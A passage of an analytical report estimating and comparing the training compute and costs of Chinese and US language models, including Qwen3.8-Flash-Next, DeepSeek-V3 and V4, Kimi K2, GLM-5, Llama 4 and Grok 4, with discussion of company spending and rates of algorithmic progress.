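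| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse, 3 billion activated) | 42% | under 80% |

Qwen3-Next needed about 2.4 times as many GPU-hours per operation as the dense model and up to 1.9 times as many as the older sparse model. The second ratio is probably close to 1.9, since Alibaba had good reason to quote a figure lower than 80% if it could. The formula leaves out some arithmetic, but the main cause is most likely lower chip efficiency. Qwen3-Next had a new kind of attention layer and four times as many experts per layer as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

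If Flash-Next had lost as much efficiency relative to Qwen3.7-Plus, it would have used more than a fifth of the older model's GPU-hours instead of about a ninth. A loss that large is unlikely, because the two models probably have the same number of experts per layer and the same mix of attention layers.

The 2025 comparison was also better controlled for data quality. Alibaba Cloud describes Qwen3-Next's training text as a uniform sample of the Qwen3 corpus, so better data can't explain the result. The company has made no such statement about Flash-Next.

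### DeepSeek

#### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has the best-documented training cost. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek lists the NVIDIA H800 GPU-hours for each training stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
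| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The hours are believable, because training V3 in that time didn't require implausibly efficient chips. V3 activates 37 billion parameters and, according to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this. Dividing by the pre-training hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each chip. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or about 17% of its peak with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic.

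DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. The total also excludes staff costs and is based on a rental price, although DeepSeek trained on its own cluster.

Critics mostly objected to how people used DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated from outside the company that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H800's generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. On that estimate, the V3 run used the equivalent of 56 hours of the full fleet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, argued that month that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not vastly different from that of US laboratories. Neither argument contradicts DeepSeek's figure, because a company can own more than a billion dollars'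 worth of servers and use $5.6 million worth of computing time on one run. The US agencies' later objection, about distilled data, is different because it concerns a cost that DeepSeek may have passed on to others.

#### R1

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025 but did not disclose its training cost until that September, in the supplementary material to a paper in *Nature*. It used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero, a first version trained only with reinforcement learning. It used another 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 to train R1 itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000.

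This figure covers only the cost of developing R1 from V3. Including V3's training brings the total to $5.87 million, excluding research costs. R1 also required preparatory work, including experiments with smaller models on older A100 chips.

#### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026. The pre-training section of *DeepSeek-V4* reports 32 trillion training tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro, but no GPU-hours or dollar cost. DeepSeek's model card for V4 doesn't list a cost either.

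V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters, so the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. V4-Pro activates 49 billion, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The formula omits attention arithmetic and post-training, which could easily take V4-Pro past the threshold.

The token counts also leave out the cost of dealing with instability. DeepSeek's engineers saw loss spikes while training V4 and found that going back to an earlier copy of the model didn't prevent new ones. They developed a method in which the router chooses experts using slightly older weights. It adds about 20% to training time while active, so they turned it on only after a spike and later returned to normal training. They describe the overall overhead as negligible.

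V4.1-Flash followed in September. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, and activates 8 billion parameters when processing a prompt but 16 billion when generating text. It can use fewer for the prompt because most prompt tokens don't require a prediction, so they skip most of the computation in the upper half of the network. Training normally requires a prediction at every token, so 16 billion is probably the right number for estimating training compute. The result is 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times the estimate for Flash-Next on 12 trillion tokens.

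### Moonshot AI

In November 2025, CNBC reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, cost $4.6 million to train. The figure came from one unnamed person, and CNBC could not verify it, according to the passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered a question about the figure on Reddit a few days later. *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) reports that Yang said it was "not an official number" and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it. He did not confirm the number or give another.

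The $4.6 million figure is close to the estimated cost of pre-training the underlying model, *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 activates 32 billion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. V3's pre-training cost about $1.6 million per 10²⁴ operations, and at that rate K2's would have cost $4.8 million. Moonshot also used H800 chips. The unnamed source may therefore have meant K2's pre-training run, but the match could be a coincidence. If the $4.6 million covered only the extra training that turned K2 into a reasoning model, it would be nearly 16 times what DeepSeek reported for R1.

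SiliconANGLE (2025) made the figure sound more impressive than it was by contrasting it with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend to develop and train their leading models. The figure is unverified and covers a single model, while those development budgets include the research that Yang said was hard to quantify.

Moonshot has advertised its 2026 model's efficiency instead of a training cost. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. Such a claim usually means that the new recipe reaches the same loss with 2.5 times less computation, not that the model cost little to train. The summary in the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion activated parameters out of 2.8 trillion but doesn't give the number of training tokens. Each trillion tokens would take 6.2 × 10²³ operations,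 more than Flash-Next's entire training if that model was trained on 12 trillion tokens.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

#### MiniMax-M1

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, reported in June 2025 that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies a price of $2.07 per GPU-hour, close to the rate DeepSeek assumed.

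The figure leaves out everything before reinforcement learning. MiniMax started from an existing model, Text-01, and first trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion activated parameters, the model needed about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations for that stage. At V3's cost per operation, the stage would have cost $3.3 million, six times the published figure, not including Text-01's own pre-training.

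#### GLM-5 and GLM-5.3-Flash

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, trained its early 2026 flagship model on 28.5 trillion tokens, and the model activates 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token, according to *GLM-5* (2026). These figures imply 6.8 × 10²⁴ training operations, about twice as many as for DeepSeek-V3.

The paper's cost claims concern DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai adopted and which reduces attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Later adopters of an idea can evidently implement it with much less training. After a short warm-up, Z.ai converted its model with only 20 billion tokens, while the Qwen team used about 200 billion for the same step in Flash-Next and DeepSeek used 943.7 billion for V3.2. DeepSeek's conversion took about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, half the estimate for Flash-Next's entire training on 12 trillion tokens.

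Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August 2026, the same day as Qwen3.8-Flash. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) calls the model ten times more cost-efficient than its predecessor. Z.ai's claim is about the cost of using the model, so it isn't comparable to Alibaba's one-ninth figure for training. In *GLM-5.3-Flash*, the company gives a discounted price of $0.045 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests and estimates that similar scores previously cost about ten times as much, but it doesn't give a training cost.

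GLM-5.3-Flash activates 18 billion parameters and has a training corpus of 30 trillion tokens. Training on that corpus once would take 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 7.5 times the estimate for Flash-Next on 12 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the estimate on 20 trillion.

#### A year's bill for computing

From the listing documents, Denain and Wu also took the sums that MiniMax and Z.ai spent on research computing.

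| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months covered | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research computing | $141 million | $216 million |
| Estimated part spent on final runs | $32 million | $27 million |

The reinforcement learning for M1 was about 0.4% of MiniMax's $141 million bill for the year. MiniMax trained several other models in that period, including its video models, so the full amount can't be attributed to M1. But without the rest of that spending, the company might not have had a base model to start from or known which method to use.

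Z.ai's total is probably too low because it includes only fees paid to outside providers, and Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. MiniMax's bill is fairly complete because it rents all of its research computing. The period covered by Z.ai's figure also ended more than seven months before GLM-5 came out. At V3's cost per operation, GLM-5's pre-training would have cost about $11 million, or 5% of that earlier year's bill.

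### How other companies shrank their models

DeepSeek and Z.ai have also replaced large models with smaller ones of similar quality. DeepSeek reports that the base model of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2 on most benchmarks, and that the base model of V4.1-Flash is comparable to that of V4-Pro. Z.ai describes the base model of GLM-5.3-Flash as competitive with that of GLM-5 on most benchmarks. The table shows what each new model used as a percentage of what the older one used. V3.2 is V3 with further training, so its token count in the table is V3's 14.8 trillion plus the 0.9 trillion for sparse attention.

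| New model and baseline | Activated parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash and V3.2 | 35% | about 200% | about 70% |
| V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro | 33% | 136% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5 | 45% | 105% | 47% |
| Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus | 35% | 33% | 12% |

DeepSeek and Alibaba cut activated parameters by almost exactly the same proportion. But DeepSeek doubled the number of training tokens for V4-Flash and saved less than a third of the operations, while Alibaba cut its token count by two-thirds. Alibaba's claim is unusual because of its token ratio, which is also the part that outsiders can't check.

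A company that expects heavy use of a small model has good reason to train it for longer, because the extra training is a one-time cost and a smaller activated size saves money on every request. Alibaba may have stopped earlier because it regarded Flash-Next as an experiment. It also trained its previous architecture preview, Qwen3-Next, on less than half of the available corpus. But it trained the later full Qwen3.5 series on more text than Qwen3. If it does the same with Qwen4, the new models could share Flash-Next's architecture but cost more to train.

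### The models on one scale

The table estimates training operations for the models above whose total token count is known or assumed, and lists them from most operations to fewest. Each estimate is six times the activated parameters times the tokens. The totals used for Qwen3.7-Plus (36 trillion tokens) and Flash-Next (12 trillion) are hypothetical.

| Model | Activated parameters | Tokens | Operations (10²⁴) | Relative to DeepSeek-V3 |
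|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion | 15.7 trillion | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 | 1.0 |
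| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 30 trillion | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 6 billion | 12 trillion (assumed) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 3 billion | 15 trillion | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Flash-Next's exact total is unknown, but it is fairly certain to rank near the bottom. Matching V4-Flash would have required training Flash-Next on 69 trillion tokens and Qwen3.7-Plus on more than 200 trillion. Flash-Next would rank below Qwen3-Next only if it trained on fewer than 7.5 trillion tokens, which would put Qwen3.7-Plus under 22.5 trillion, far fewer than Qwen3 used.

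Small differences in the table mean little because the companies split text into tokens differently, some of the tokens represent images, and a model with a corpus of 30 trillion tokens may not have been trained on each token exactly once.

Flash-Next's base model nevertheless scores well against models that took far more computation to train. Alibaba and DeepSeek both report base-model results on nine of the same tests: MMLU, MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU, SuperGPQA, BBH, GSM8K, MATH and MGSM. Flash-Next averages 81.9, compared with 78.1 for V4-Flash and 80.8 for V4-Pro, and it beats V4-Flash on every test except MMMLU. Each company ran its own tests, so a gap of a few points may come from differences in setup.

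These nine tests also barely measure recall of rare facts. V4-Pro leads V4-Flash by less than three points on them, but by 25 points on SimpleQA Verified and 29 on FACTS Parametric, which both test factual recall. Alibaba's base-model comparison includes neither. If training on less text left Flash-Next able to recall fewer facts, its published base-model scores would hardly show it. Its low score on AA-Omniscience, the one outside test where it scored below Qwen3.7-Plus, is at least consistent with weaker recall.

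## Training costs of US models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely say what a model cost to train. They also no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Most US cost figures therefore come from executives' remarks, outside estimates or company-wide accounts. Outsiders can't check these figures the way they can check DeepSeek's GPU-hours against the size of its model.

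The exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download. Meta and OpenAI have published GPU-hours for some of these, and those models are the fairest US comparison for Flash-Next.

### Open-weight models

Meta's model cards list the training tokens and the hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for each Llama model. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b lists 2.1 million H100 hours but gives the token count only as "trillions". The table prices every hour at $2. The low estimate for Flash-Next assumes 12 trillion tokens at 40% utilization, and the high one assumes 20 trillion at 25%.

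| Model | Released | Total parameters | Activated | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $62 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 5.0 million | $10 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
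| Flash-Next (illustration) | August 2026 | 125 billion | 6 billion | 0.3–0.8 million | $0.6–1.6 million |

Meta cut its training cost by more than a factor of nine well over a year before Alibaba did. Llama 4 Maverick took one-thirteenth of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released less than nine months earlier. The two base models scored about the same on Meta's own tests, with Maverick getting 85.5 on MMLU against 85.2, and 61.2 on MATH against 53.5. Much of the saving came from replacing a dense model with a sparse one. Meta also trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and Maverick's 2.4 million GPU-hours don't include the cost of Behemoth.

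Maverick is also almost exactly the size of Qwen3.7-Plus, Alibaba's baseline, with the same 17 billion activated parameters. Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If Qwen3.7-Plus was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it took about two-thirds more operations. So Qwen3.7-Plus was probably no cheaper to train than a US model of the same size from the previous year.

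The closest match to Flash-Next is gpt-oss-120b, which is slightly smaller in both total and activated parameters. Its training took 2.1 million GPU-hours, 2.6 to 7 times the estimates for Flash-Next, but it is unclear what those hours include. If they all went into pre-training at 25% utilization, the run would have covered about 61 trillion tokens, more than the 45 trillion DeepSeek reports for V4.1-Flash. OpenAI probably either counted some post-training or ran its chips at lower utilization. The estimates for Flash-Next cover only pre-training, so the gap in pre-training may be smaller.

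Flash-Next scored 91.7% on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 80.1% OpenAI reported for gpt-oss-120b, though post-training probably explains part of that lead.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra is much larger. When NVIDIA announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it described Ultra as having about 500 billion parameters, with up to 50 billion activated. At that size, training on a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²³ operations, so Ultra would use as many operations in about 1.4 trillion tokens as Flash-Next did in its whole 12-trillion-token run. NVIDIA trained the family's smallest model, Nano, on 25 trillion tokens. Training Ultra on that many would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 took.

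### Executives' remarks

The best-known figure for a US model comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When asked at an event in April 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more than that, but he didn't say which expenses he was counting.

In a podcast interview in mid-2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the cost of current models at around $100 million and said that some models then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". He declined to give an exact number, but added that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. A month later, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that future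 models would be much bigger.

These remarks are compatible, because Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-sized model and Amodei's billion-dollar figure referred to the largest runs anywhere. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million to train, DeepSeek-V3, at $5.6 million, cost about a fifth as much. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor but also in not making Anthropic look wasteful, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more.

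### Outside estimates

Researchers have to estimate the training cost of a closed model from how many chips the company used, for how long, and what an hour of chip time cost. The hourly cost is the most contentious of these. One method uses the market rate for renting the chips. Another takes a share of their purchase price, based on how much of their working life the training run used up, and adds the cost of electricity.

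Cost estimates depend heavily on the method. In 2024, Epoch AI used the purchase-price method and estimated $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. The 2024 Stanford AI Index used rental prices and published $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The two methods rank the models in opposite order. Google makes its own chips, so outsiders have to guess what they cost to produce, and the rental price includes a profit that Google doesn't pay to itself. On average across the models studied, rental prices gave about twice the cost that purchase prices did.

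Both figures for GPT-4 are below $100 million, but Altman said it cost more than that. He may have included the cost of experiments and staff. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* also estimated full development costs for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and other key models. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, and most of the rest was pay for research staff.

#### Grok 4

Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 50 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and between 700 and 1,200 times the estimates for Flash-Next.

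| Assumptions for Grok 4 | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35% utilization, $1.50 an hour | 400 million | $0.6 billion |
| 40% utilization, $2 an hour | 350 million | $0.7 billion |
| 25% utilization, $2 an hour | 560 million | $1.1 billion |

These are rental prices, which are usually about twice the owner's cost, so running the chips would have cost xAI roughly $0.3 billion to $0.55 billion. That range agrees with the highest figure in Epoch AI's database of models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts that database up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, that is about $400 million. The chart counts hardware and energy in 2023 dollars and carries a warning of substantial uncertainty.

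The agreement between the two calculations is limited evidence that they are correct, because both depend on the same organization's estimates of the same training run. A threefold error in the number of operations would cause a threefold error in the cost.

Stanford's 2026 chapter on research and development tracks computation, power and emissions rather than dollars. It estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 122 times as much carbon dioxide as training DeepSeek-V3, close to the 150-fold difference in operations. The report says US models are generally more computationally intensive than Chinese ones, but that it can't fully substantiate this for recent years because US companies don't report their training compute.

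For OpenAI's models of the period, there is only an upper limit on training cost. Denain and Wu cite an Epoch AI estimate that the company spent a total of about $500 million of its 2024 research budget on the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. If the estimate is right, no single model's final run cost more than that.

#### How fast the largest runs are growing

Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the cost of the most expensive final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. It forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI now reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Costs grew more slowly than computation because chips came to deliver more computation per dollar.

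There is no comparably solid estimate for any individual US model from 2026. Extending the 3.5-fold annual trend by one year from a $400 million run would give $1.4 billion, but that projection is not evidence of what any model cost.

### What US companies spend in total

Company accounts are more reliable than estimates for single models, but they combine the cost of creating models with the cost of running them for customers. Epoch AI used press reports to roughly separate these costs for Anthropic in 2025, and took the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents.

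| | Period | Research and training | Serving users | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. It inferred the cost of serving users from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. The table still shows that Anthropic's research computing cost more than 20 times as much as MiniMax's, even allowing for the shorter period. If final runs accounted for the same 10–23% of research computing that Denain and Wu found at other companies, Anthropic spent $0.4–0.9 billion on them in 2025 across all its models.

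Anthropic now spends far more. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They were $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, in the third quarter alone, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026), which cites the company's amended filing for a stock market listing. At that rate, the lowest estimate for training Flash-Next, $0.6 million, would pay for about eight minutes of Anthropic's computing.

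That comparison doesn't measure efficiency, because the $9.9 billion covers serving customers as well as research. The serving part has probably grown faster than the research part, since more paid use requires more chips and Anthropic's revenue in the quarter was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Part of the increase also came from higher prices, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones for comparable computing.

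OpenAI's reported figures are harder to break down. Dina (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. These figures imply costs of about $21 billion in three months, including staff, sales and serving a very large number of free users. The last year with an estimate for research computing alone is 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it. Dividing a company's quarterly costs by its number of new models therefore gives a training cost per model that is many times too high.

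### Is Alibaba more efficient than US laboratories?

Alibaba's ratio compares two of its own models, so it doesn't show how Qwen3.8-Flash's training cost compares with that of US models. A ninth of Qwen3.7-Plus's cost could be ordinary by US standards if Qwen3.7-Plus was expensive for its quality, but would be remarkable if it was already cheap. Judging this requires knowing how fast the cost of training a model to a given quality is falling across the industry.

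#### Measured rates of progress

In one of the first measurements, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.68 times a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Amodei cites the 1.68 figure in his essay but thinks progress has sped up to about fourfold a year, which is an insider's guess rather than a measurement.

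| Source | Gain in a year | Gain in six months | Time to reach a ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | 4 times | 2 times | 1.6 years |

Alibaba released Flash-Next about six months after Qwen3.5, the model that Qwen3.7-Plus probably continues. A ninefold gain in six months would be much faster than all three rates. The designs are further apart in time than the releases, since Alibaba had already shown most of the Qwen3.5 layout in Qwen3-Next in September 2025. But even a full year at Amodei's rate gives only a fourfold gain.

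One possible explanation is that the two base models differ more than their scores suggest, for example in how many facts they can recall. Another is that Alibaba adopted several improvements at once. Muon, multi-branch residual paths and n-gram tables all came from outside the company, and a developer that introduces a year or two of other people's ideas in one release will appear to progress much faster than the trend. Amodei writes that frontier companies regularly find gains of around 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and very occasionally 10 times, so a large jump isn't impossible.

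Comparisons with US models give more ordinary results. Training gpt-oss-120b, released a year before Flash-Next, took an estimated 2.6 to 7 times as many GPU-hours. The rates of progress given by Ho and colleagues and by Amodei predict a gap of 2.8 to 4 times over a year. Maverick, released almost 17 months before Flash-Next, took an estimated 3 to 8 times as many GPU-hours, and the same rates predict 4 to 7. Flash-Next is probably better than both US models, so the gaps would be wider at equal quality. On the available numbers, though, most of its advantage over them is what one would expect from its later release.

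#### The case that chip shortages made Chinese laboratories more efficient

US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, which gives those companies a stronger reason to get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's figures offer some evidence that they do. The published chip-hours and token counts imply that V3 performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on each chip. Meta's Llama 4 models, which are also sparse, reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ (Maverick) and 2.3 × 10¹⁴ (Scout), so DeepSeek got 30–50% more work from each chip, despite the slower connections between its H800s. Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B also reached 3.4 × 10¹⁴, but dense models are easier to train efficiently.

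The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report summarized in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Yet Stanford HAI counted 30 notable AI models from China in 2025, compared with 50 from the US.

However, it costs less to follow other developers than to lead. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model of a given quality costs half as much to train six months later, even if the follower has no special skill. A follower can also skip experiments that others have already done, or train on a leader's outputs. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in research budgets, reasoning that a company that copies what works should spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

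Amodei rejects the idea that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations. In January 2025 he guessed that the company's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major US laboratories had, and credited its results to talented engineers. He was arguing for stricter export controls at the time, and evidence that the controls had made Chinese companies more inventive would have weakened his argument. He also expected the gap in chips to grow with the next generation, so even if he was right about DeepSeek in 2024, he may be wrong about Chinese companies in 2026.

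#### The case that everyone gains and US laboratories build larger models

Amodei's explanation is that every laboratory becomes more efficient at a similar pace, and the leading ones spend the savings on better models. If a new method doubles what a dollar of training buys, a company with $100 million for its next model still spends $100 million, because the more capable model is worth more than the money saved. Training costs then rise even as the cost of reaching any fixed level of quality falls.

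By this reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 was about as cheap as the trend predicted. Amodei expected normal progress to make a model three to four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o by late 2024. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind them on the scaling curve, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much. The actual difference from Sonnet was probably smaller. The argument is weakest in its fourfold annual rate, which Amodei guessed. At the 2.8-fold annual rate of Ho and colleagues, with about nine months between the training runs, the expected difference would be a little over fourfold, and V3 at a fifth of Sonnet's cost would be slightly cheaper than expected.

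Spending patterns fit his account well. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year while algorithms have improved severalfold a year, and Epoch AI finds that total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some efficiency gains appear to go to customers instead of into larger models. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, though competition can also force prices down without any gain in efficiency.

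Limited money can lead US developers to make similar savings. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The model has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 and trained on far fewer tokens than other leading models. The institute achieved this mainly by removing duplicates and choosing better text. Stanford HAI calls the model's results comparable on several benchmarks, but the gap is wide on the one it charts, a 2025 mathematics competition on which Olmo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 scored 92.7%.

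The methods also spread quickly between countries. Researchers at NVIDIA and MIT invented Gated DeltaNet, and a small group of independent US researchers developed the first version of Muon.

The second explanation fits the disclosed runs better, though Chinese companies may also be somewhat better at keeping restricted chips busy. It also fits Alibaba's own releases, since the largest Qwen3.8 model needs about 16 times as much computation per training token as Flash-Next.
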